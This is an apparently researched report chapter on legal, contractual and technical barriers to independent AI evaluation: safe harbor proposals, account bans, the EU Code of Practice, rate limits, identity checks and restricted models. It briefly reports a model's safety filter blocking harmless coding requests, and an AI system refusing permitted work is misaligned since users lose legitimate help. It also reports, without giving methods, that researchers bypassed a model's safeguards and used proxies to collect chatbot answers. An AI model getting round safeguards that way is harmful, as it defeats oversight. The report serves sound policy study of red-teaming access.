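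The remaining legal basis for enforcing the terms is contract law. Companies can easily form a contract by making customers click to accept the terms or by displaying a clear link to them. But some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law allows people to copy. The terms also bind only those who agreed to them, so someone else who finds a model's outputs online can use those outputs. A court may also reject a term that restricts competition because it conflicts with antitrust law or other public policy. Henderson and Lemley think clauses that restrict competitors are more likely to be unenforceable than some clauses that prohibit harmful uses. At the end of 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although people broke them openly and often.

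Their argument is strongest against limits on copying and reusing outputs. It gives evaluators less help against a promise not to benchmark a service or disclose how well it performs, because that promise does not depend on who owns the outputs. A court might treat it like a DeWitt clause, whose legality the Network Associates ruling left open.

Even an unenforceable term can discourage research. Midjourney's terms of December 2023 warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were then investigating whether image generators reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney removed the threat after researchers complained that it discouraged such investigations.

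The bigger weakness in relying on the courts is that a provider can act without them. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can generally refuse access to whomever it likes, and that a company serving its model through an API can enforce its rules by closing accounts. OpenAI did so in January 2024, when it banned the developer of a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets the company withdraw access for business reasons "or no reason where permitted by applicable law". Its business terms also let it block particular prompts or answers without notice if it reasonably suspects a violation, which could distort a test in progress.

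An evaluator who thinks a suspension is unlawful can sue, but SpaceXSI's business terms require disputes to be heard in courts in Wichita County, Texas. The model may also be out of date before the case ends. Enforcement depends on the provider noticing a violation, and Henderson and Lemley found it unclear how closely companies monitor their customers. A small test may well go unnoticed until the evaluator publishes the results under their own name.

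## Account suspensions, safe harbor and legal rights of access

Evaluators are more likely to lose an account for testing a model's harmful behavior than for testing its skills. A benchmark of harmful behavior may send hundreds of requests for malware, hate speech or instructions for making weapons, to test whether the model refuses them. Each request can breach the usage policy even if the model refuses it, and automatic monitoring can flag the account before anyone asks about the requests' purpose.

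Providers close so many accounts that they have little room to judge each case individually. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. In the previous half-year, it reversed 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about one in thirty. The figures cover every kind of user and violation, and most of the bans probably had nothing to do with research. The reversals show that a ban can be a mistake, but a researcher's appeal would be one among hundreds of thousands.

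### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to stop penalizing good-faith research. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Many companies already made such promises to people who looked for security holes in their software, and other researchers had proposed one for the study of social media platforms. In December 2023, the Hacking Policy Council, a cybersecurity policy group, had already proposed that governments extend legal protections to independent red teaming of AI (attacking a system to find its flaws).

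The 23 researchers compared the policies of seven developers. Some developers protected security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, but those protections mostly excluded attempts to make a model produce something harmful.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its policy | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | Yes |
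| Anthropic | Security research, with good faith judged by the company | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security research, with good faith judged by the company | No | No |
| Cohere | No general promise, but allowed adversarial tests if testers reported harmful outputs at once | No | No |
| Google | None | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

*Source: Longpre and colleagues, early 2024.*

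OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbor promise after reading a draft of the paper, but the researchers still found it unclear which activities the promise covered. Anthropic and Meta each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so nobody could know before starting work whether they would be protected.

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. He had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and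 email addresses made new accounts hard to open.

One described case and an unknown number of anonymous ones are not enough to show how often companies suspend researchers. The paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Its account of the wider damage comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, who had a stake in the proposal. They described choosing milder attacks than they might have, sharing results only with close contacts, and waiting to see what happened to whoever went first. But the conversations did not include anyone the risk had deterred completely, so they could understate the problem.

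Enforcement can also distort a measurement even when no account is suspended. When a harmful request fails, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the model declined it, a separate filter blocked it or the interface cut off the answer. Evaluators need to distinguish these cases to measure the safety of the model itself.

The paper proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws, which typically require them to report a flaw promptly and keep the details private for a fixed period, usually 90 days. The company would waive any of its terms that forbade the research. It would also treat the testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, which lets companies sue people who use their computers without permission. OpenAI had already argued in its copyright dispute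 with *The New York Times* that the newspaper's probing of its models amounted to hacking. A company's promise covers only its own lawsuits, so a researcher who generated illegal images could still face prosecution.

Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it closed by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. This promise matters more to most evaluators because providers generally enforce their terms by closing accounts rather than suing, and a researcher may need the account for other projects.

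### Bad actors posing as researchers

One objection is that anyone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model's safeguards, and providers often can't tell the difference. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic cut off biology researchers because they had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, though it didn't know whether they meant any harm. One reportedly reached Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account.

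Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance by submitting a form with their names, institution and API key, the forbidden topics they plan to test, and the dates. If monitoring flagged an account, the company would look for a matching form and could suspend the account as usual if it found none. If it found one, it would check that the institution was recognized, that the prompts matched the plan, and that the researcher had not broken the disclosure rules. If it still had doubts, it could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer outside the company and with a deadline such as 30 days.

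Universities or other trusted bodies could also approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the API keys they issued. The company being tested would then no longer choose its evaluators, unless it partnered only with friendly institutions. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data.

The researchers also argue that a safe harbor should protect conduct, judged after the fact, rather than a type of person. Someone who lied about their purpose would fail that review and be as exposed to a lawsuit as before. Judging conduct afterward addresses concerns about legal immunity well, but it works less well when the model's output is itself dangerous, because by then the user may already have working instructions for making a pathogen. Registration deals with that case better, since the company knows who is asking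 before the test begins.

Registration favors people with institutional affiliations. Southen, the paper's example of an unfairly suspended evaluator, might well have failed the affiliation check. The paper concedes that its proposals need a fuller defense against counterarguments and more evidence about how they would affect misuse.

### What developers have adopted since

Three of the researchers took the idea to the US government in June 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that, as of February 2025, still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Seven companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would allow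 outside testing, but Stanford's researchers judged that the companies had kept their commitments unevenly, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*.

The most concrete offer since then came from HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that let companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems. In January 2026 it announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbor that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from terms that would interfere with the research. The company also agrees not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical safeguards, and to confirm their good faith if someone else sues them.

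The statement comes close to the legal promise proposed in 2024 but is weaker on account suspensions. Waiving the terms should remove the usual reason for closing an account, but the company does not promise to restore closed accounts or provide an independent appeal. The protection covers only research on the company's own systems that researchers report to it while the program is running, and the results must mainly serve to make the system or its users safer. A test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack fits that description, but a ranking of ten models on science questions may not.

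HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith and not to withdraw protection after the fact. Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI statement, while new programs get its older promise for security research by default.

HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any AI developer as an adopter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally controlled outside research more tightly, and that neither company answered its request for comment. OpenAI selected members of its testing network through applications, and some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, testers were to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability existed, and to coordinate with the company before publishing.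 OpenAI's page on reporting flaws also focuses on security vulnerabilities. The closest thing to a safe harbor that most leading developers have signed is a European code, described below.

### Rights of access in the United States

Researchers have also sought an exemption under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, supporters requested an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. It would have covered tests for biased or sexually explicit outputs and for outputs that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

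In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, advised against the exemption. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important, but found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, and thought that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had taken a different view. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said that the office was not judging the research itself, which "simply is not within the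 scope of 1201".

That reasoning fits the problem most evaluators have. An exemption would have protected them from one kind of lawsuit, but it could not have made a company reopen an account. The refusal did not make the research illegal, but it left some uncertainty for people who get past a model's safeguards, since a company could still try to argue that those safeguards are the kind of locks the law protects. The U.S. Copyright Office renewed an existing exemption for good-faith security research without opposition. The next round is due in 2027.

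No US federal or state law appears to give independent evaluators a right to test a company's model. The Department of Justice has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. A promise not to prosecute also doesn't oblige a company to give evaluators access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework leading AI companies agreed with the White House in August 2026 is voluntary. California's AI safety law, SB 53, does not create a right of access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to add rules to the law.

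### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those that provide the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter has separate provisions for outside evaluation before and after a model's release.

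Before releasing a model, a signatory company must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and secure systems, and must agree to protect any confidential information they receive. The company must give them enough access, information, time and computing power for the tests. It may not store or analyze their prompts or the model's answers without permission, which helps evaluators keep their test questions secret.

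After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of the model on the market. Evaluators must also get that version's written reasoning, where it exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards shows what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't easily find out. Signatories may not train their models on the tests without the evaluators' permission.

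The same provision forbids "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the Code covers both promises proposed in 2024. Evaluators keep this protection if they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and if they follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

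The protection is much narrower than a general safe harbor because it appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted. Companies must publish their selection criteria, but the provision sets no minimum number of evaluators and gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. A researcher who runs the same prompts through an ordinary API account gets no clear protection.

Whether a test qualifies also depends on its subject. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, but a test of whether an image generator copies films, like Southen's, would probably not qualify.

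There are also two exceptions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in full. One lets a company skip outside evaluation, both before and after release, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code or been through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect new dangers. This exception makes sense for minor updates, but the company runs the benchmarks itself, so it can use its own scores to justify excluding outside evaluators. It must explain the comparison in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules.

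The other exception applies only before release. A company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days.

The Code applies only to companies that sign it. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in early 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the AI Act, and can show that it does in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that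 only about 5 to 15 companies had models advanced enough for it to cover.

### How much access the Code requires

The Code calls for "adequate" or "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, defined by the access to the model, information about it and time to test it that a company gives an evaluator. They matched each level to one of the Code's standards for appropriate practice.

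| Level | Model access | Information about the model | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Gray-box | Substantial | "State of the art" | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

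The case for higher levels of access is that they help evaluators make fewer mistakes. Log-probabilities can make estimates less noisy, and access to a model's internal workings can expose dangerous abilities that prompts alone miss. More time also helps prevent false alarms, because evaluators can debug and repeat their tests.

Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. People who test for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Companies would still need to find staff to run them.

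The proposed levels have no official standing. A company could use the lowest one to argue that black-box access meets the Code, which would leave many evaluators with about the same access they have now. That argument would be hard to defend for a major new model, because the Code lists a model's internal activations and raw outputs among the things evaluators should get where appropriate.

### Enforcement by late 2026

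The AI Act's rules have covered new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It spent that time gathering information from companies and discussing compliance with them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate, and its powers include demanding information, accessing models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before the rules took effect generally have until August 2027 to comply. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories simpler compliance.

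There is little public evidence that the Code has improved evaluators' access so far. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Anthropic had signed the Code, but they had far less than the 20 business days it mentions. That does not prove a breach, because the Code gives the figure as an example and allows exceptions. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, thought it hard to predict how the AI Office would use its new powers. Because those powers belong to the office, an evaluator whom a company turns away would have to persuade the office to act.

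## Rate limits, identity checks and restricted models

Evaluators may be unable to run a test even when the contract allows it. New accounts have low rate limits, some models require proof of identity, and some are available only to organizations the developer has approved.

### Usage tiers

Providers place each account in a usage tier, which sets its rate and spending limits. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, customers move up automatically as they buy credit, and a total of $500 is enough to reach the highest standard tier. Google makes customers wait as well as pay. Anthropic publishes no price for moving up. According to its *Rate limits*, it assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and customers can ask for higher limits.

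| Provider and tier | How an account qualifies | Spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 a month | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 a month | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 a month | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | $500 a month | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
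| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 a month | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 a month | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| Google Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 | Shown only in the account |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | Shown only in the account |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Shown only in the account |

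*Token limits are for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Sources: OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026; Google, July 2026.*

OpenAI and Anthropic list no daily cap for these two models. Google caps requests per day, but customers have to look up the number in their own accounts. Turkot, in *Requests per day upgrade gemini 3*, and Pasaribu, in *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*, were both told this when they asked on Google's forum for the daily caps at each tier. Turkot's Tier 1 account allowed 250 requests a day to Gemini 3 Pro, so sixteen passes through GPQA Diamond would take 13 days.

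An evaluator can also lose the first month after a release to Google's waiting period. Spending on any Google Cloud service counts toward the higher tiers, so a university that already rents Google's computers may qualify at once, while a new nonprofit has to wait. Creating more API keys doesn't help at OpenAI or Anthropic, because their limits apply to the whole organization.

The providers' reasons for these limits are mostly sensible. OpenAI wants to stop malicious floods of requests, share capacity fairly and keep its servers from overloading. To prevent fraud, Anthropic may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than those in the table. But benchmarking doesn't look like ordinary use, because an evaluator may send almost no requests for weeks and then a huge number when a new model comes out.

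### How long a large test takes

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and an agent uses 2 million tokens on each. The whole run needs 1 billion tokens, and the rate limit determines how quickly one account can send them.

| Tokens per minute | Shortest possible run | Example of an account with this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 23 days | GPT-5, lowest paid tier, until OpenAI raised the limit in 2025 |
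| 500,000 | 33 hours | GPT-5, lowest paid tier, after the increase |
| 1 million | 17 hours | GPT-6 Astra, lowest paid tier |
| 2 million | 8 hours 20 minutes | GPT-5, Tier 3, after the increase |
| 40 million | 25 minutes | GPT-6 Astra, highest tier |

The GPT-5 figures come from a thread on OpenAI's forum, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, in which one customer complained that a single request could exceed the 30,000-token limit.

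Rate limits have risen so much that the spending cap may now be the bigger obstacle. A benchmark run that used a billion input tokens would cost $8,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, sixteen times the monthly cap of Anthropic's Start tier. The actual bill could be much lower, because an agent resends most of its transcript at every step and Anthropic charges less for text it has cached from an earlier request. But even at a quarter of the list price, the run would exceed the monthly caps of both the Start and Build tiers. An account that reaches its cap stops working until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit.

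Caching speeds up the run too, since Anthropic doesn't count cached text toward its standard input limit. If 80% of the input came from the cache, the Start tier's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute would allow 2.5 million in total. The billion tokens would then take under seven hours, provided the replies stayed within the separate output limit.

The 25-minute figure for OpenAI's highest tier is unrealistic. OpenAI advises customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute to raise their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An evaluator who started at 1 million and followed that advice would need a little over two hours to finish the run. An agent also must wait for each reply before sending its next request, so a run can't finish faster than its slowest task.

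Batch services help with simpler tests by letting the evaluator submit all the questions together and collect the answers later, under separate limits. Anthropic accepts 100,000 requests in one batch even at the Start tier, enough for about 500 passes through GPQA Diamond. Google's Tier 1 was much tighter in July 2026, allowing 5 million queued tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared with 500 million at Tier 2. Batches are little use for testing agents, because each request depends on the reply to the previous one.

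### When failed requests count as wrong answers

An API that receives too many requests returns an error, which a poorly written scoring program may count as a wrong answer. The evaluator's program should wait and try again, pausing longer after each failure. Resending immediately uses up more of the limit at OpenAI, where failed requests also count toward it.

Even a small rate of failed requests can lower a model's score in agent tests. Suppose a model could solve 70% of the tasks, each task takes 50 requests, and one request in 500 fails permanently. About 9.5% of the tasks would then end early (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). If the evaluator counted these as failures, the model's score would fall to about 63%.

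Leaving those tasks out can bias the score upward instead, because long tasks are often harder and make more requests, so they are more likely to hit an error. Rerunning the affected tasks from the beginning is safer.

Rate limits can also lower scores on benchmarks with timeouts. If an agent has an hour per task and the clock keeps running while it waits to send its next request, it can run out of time on a low-tier account on tasks it would finish on a higher-tier one. The same model could then score lower when a student tests it than when a large company does.

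Some errors are easy to misread. An account that reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap gets the same type of error as one that has sent requests too quickly, but retrying won't work until the cap resets or is raised. A program that checks only the error type could mark hundreds of remaining tasks as failures. OpenAI can reject requests from an account within its limits because the account's traffic rose too fast or the model is overloaded.

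OpenAI counts each request against the rate limit as either the maximum reply length or the estimated size of the prompt, whichever is larger. Allowing long replies therefore uses up the limit faster, while a low maximum risks cutting off the answer. Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model actually writes.

### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations that wanted access to its most advanced models. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the company wanted to reduce unsafe uses of AI. In a forum post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer objected to handing over biometric data and to a rule that one person's ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

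That rule blocked legitimate customers. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, one customer reported verifying a personal account and then being unable to verify the business account that needed the new models. The customer was advised to find another ID or wait 90 days. Such complaints show that the checks can go wrong, but not how often, or how many of the people affected were evaluators.

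The current rules are stricter in one respect, since a person can verify only one account or organization, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Attempting more may lead to blocked access. A professor who has verified a private account may therefore need a colleague to verify the laboratory's. OpenAI may ask for business records, a physical government ID and a selfie, depending on the product or model. Nobody can manually override a refusal, and OpenAI won't give further details about the decision. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, and those who pass may still need separate approval for some models.

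Anthropic asks for identity or business verification in what it describes as a few use cases, to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users get several attempts and can then submit a help form if, for example, they have trouble verifying an unusual document.

Identity checks also make anonymous testing harder. An evaluator who has shown a passport has to trust the company to treat the account like any other.

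### Bans by country and ownership

Many researchers can't open an account because of where they live or who owns their employer. Anthropic already barred use from China and some other regions, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries. RTÉ reported that the new rule covered any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that authoritarian governments could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

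OpenAI also doesn't offer its products in China but has been more willing to sell to Chinese companies abroad. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A Chinese-owned evaluator might therefore be able to test GPT, but not Claude, from Singapore.

Enforcement tightened during 2026. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described new efforts to detect companies that reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. In November, Anthropic updated its policy to make access depend on both location and ownership. Some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership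 Key to Claude Access* (2026). The policy concerns where people are, not their citizenship, so these reports don't show that a Chinese researcher in London would lose access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that on November 20 OpenAI would start screening services that give users direct access to its models, which could affect evaluators who test many models through one reseller.

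These bans may be justified on security grounds, but they make outside checking lopsided. American researchers can download leading Chinese models and test them however they like, while researchers in China have no approved way to check Anthropic's claims about Claude.

Governments can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* called the result a de facto ban. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

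An outside test had prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but most outsiders couldn't compare those models with Fable 5 while it was offline.

Fable 5 also came back with a different safety filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said it would pass each blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and notify the user. An evaluator who missed those notices could publish a score for Fable 5 that included answers from Opus 4.8.

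### Models that outsiders cannot buy

Developers keep some models for internal use, and outsiders can test these only through a special arrangement, such as embedded access. Other models go only to a few customers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software, instead of releasing it publicly. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic did this because the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

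About 50 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, which supports Anthropic's case for caution. But their job was to scan their own software, not to publish benchmark scores. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Most readers could not rerun the tests in it.

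Anthropic has since compromised by restricting one version of a model and selling another publicly. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs, and everyone else can buy Fable at the same price.

For most subjects, testing Fable is nearly as good as testing Mythos. Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The difference matters in cybersecurity and biology, where Fable's safeguards block some requests and Anthropic published Mythos's scores instead. Ordinary customers can't reproduce those scores, even though they measure the abilities that worry people most. Readers also can't easily compare them with other developers' results. On the cybersecurity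 benchmark CyScenarioBench, Anthropic listed 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' scores came from different sets of tasks.

An evaluator can apply to the verification programs, but Anthropic describes them as programs for defenders and life scientists, so someone who only wants to measure dangerous abilities may not qualify. Approved customers must generally also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This is a reasonable precaution with such a model, but it gives the company a copy of any secret test questions.

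### Why the API may not match the chat product

Most people use these models through a chat website or app, where the company can add its own instructions, safety filters, web search and memories of earlier conversations. An API test leaves out much of this.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the ChatGPT website with the API for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They asked each question three times through the website and three times through the API, both with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses within a week.

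| Benchmark | Web search | Correct, website | Correct, API | Answer changed between runs, website | Answer changed between runs, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 79.1% | 81.9% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| BBQ | On | 75.9% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 85.9% | 88.5% | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| SafetyBench | On | 84.4% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 12.8% |

*Source: Encarnación and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of questions that did not get the same answer all three times.*

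The differences in accuracy were small, and those on BBQ could be due to chance. The SafetyBench differences were statistically significant, though the researchers did not correct these particular tests for multiple comparisons. Turning on web search made both the API and the website less accurate, and on SafetyBench the API's accuracy fell so much that the website became more accurate than the API. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have missed this.

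The sources differed much more. When answering the same questions, the website and the API shared only about 4% of their cited web pages, although some of the difference may be ordinary variation between searches. The website also listed extra sources in a side panel that the API didn't return. An API test of ChatGPT's citations would therefore be a poor guide to what users see.

The study is less convincing on refusals. The researchers argue that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. But they recorded only six refusals, on four questions, all from the bias test. That is too few to judge ChatGPT's safeguards, especially since the questions weren't requests for dangerous help.

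The study probably understates some differences between the products, because single multiple-choice questions from logged-out users don't show the effects of memory or personalization. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to study these effects in chatbots that give health advice. They created simulated patients with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination into conversations. They wanted to know whether a chatbot would tell different patients different things, or agree with a patient who was wrong.

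They ran into five barriers:

- Simple factual questions got stable answers, which hid a tendency to agree with the user that emerged only over a longer conversation.
- The websites didn't disclose whether location, cookies or earlier chats affected an answer, and researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean state.
- Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing.
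- Checking facts wasn't enough, because an accurate answer can still reassure a patient too much. Using another model as the judge risked sharing the tested model's bias toward agreeable answers.
- The products changed without version names that researchers could cite, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

The paper does not report how often the chatbots misled the simulated patients or how many tests the websites blocked, so it is better evidence of the obstacles than of the harm. Only the barrier involving terms, rate limits and bot detection is mainly about permission. Even if a company removed it, researchers would still struggle to tell whether two patients got different answers because of their profiles or by chance.

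API testing avoids many of these problems but leaves out the features the researchers wanted to study. Encarnación and colleagues instead collected the website's answers with automated browsers. They spaced out their requests and sent them through rotating proxies, intermediate computers that change the apparent source of the traffic. A university might refuse to approve this method because OpenAI's terms have banned automated collection outside the API.

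Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to give researchers approved access to the chat products themselves, under a system that allows large tests, protects privacy and records what each researcher did. They also want companies to disclose which information about a user can affect health advice, and regulators to require monitoring after release, as they can for some medical devices.

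## Knowing which model version was tested

An evaluator with a working account still has to establish which model answered the questions. Four different things can go wrong:

- A name such as "latest" can start pointing to a newer model.
- A dated snapshot can keep its weights while the provider changes what surrounds them: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the safety filters, the routing of requests or the numerical precision.
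- A company that hosts an open-weight model can serve a compressed copy, or another model altogether.
- The provider can retire the model, after which outsiders can't repeat the test.

Requesting a dated snapshot solves only the problem of changing names.

### Names that point to changing models

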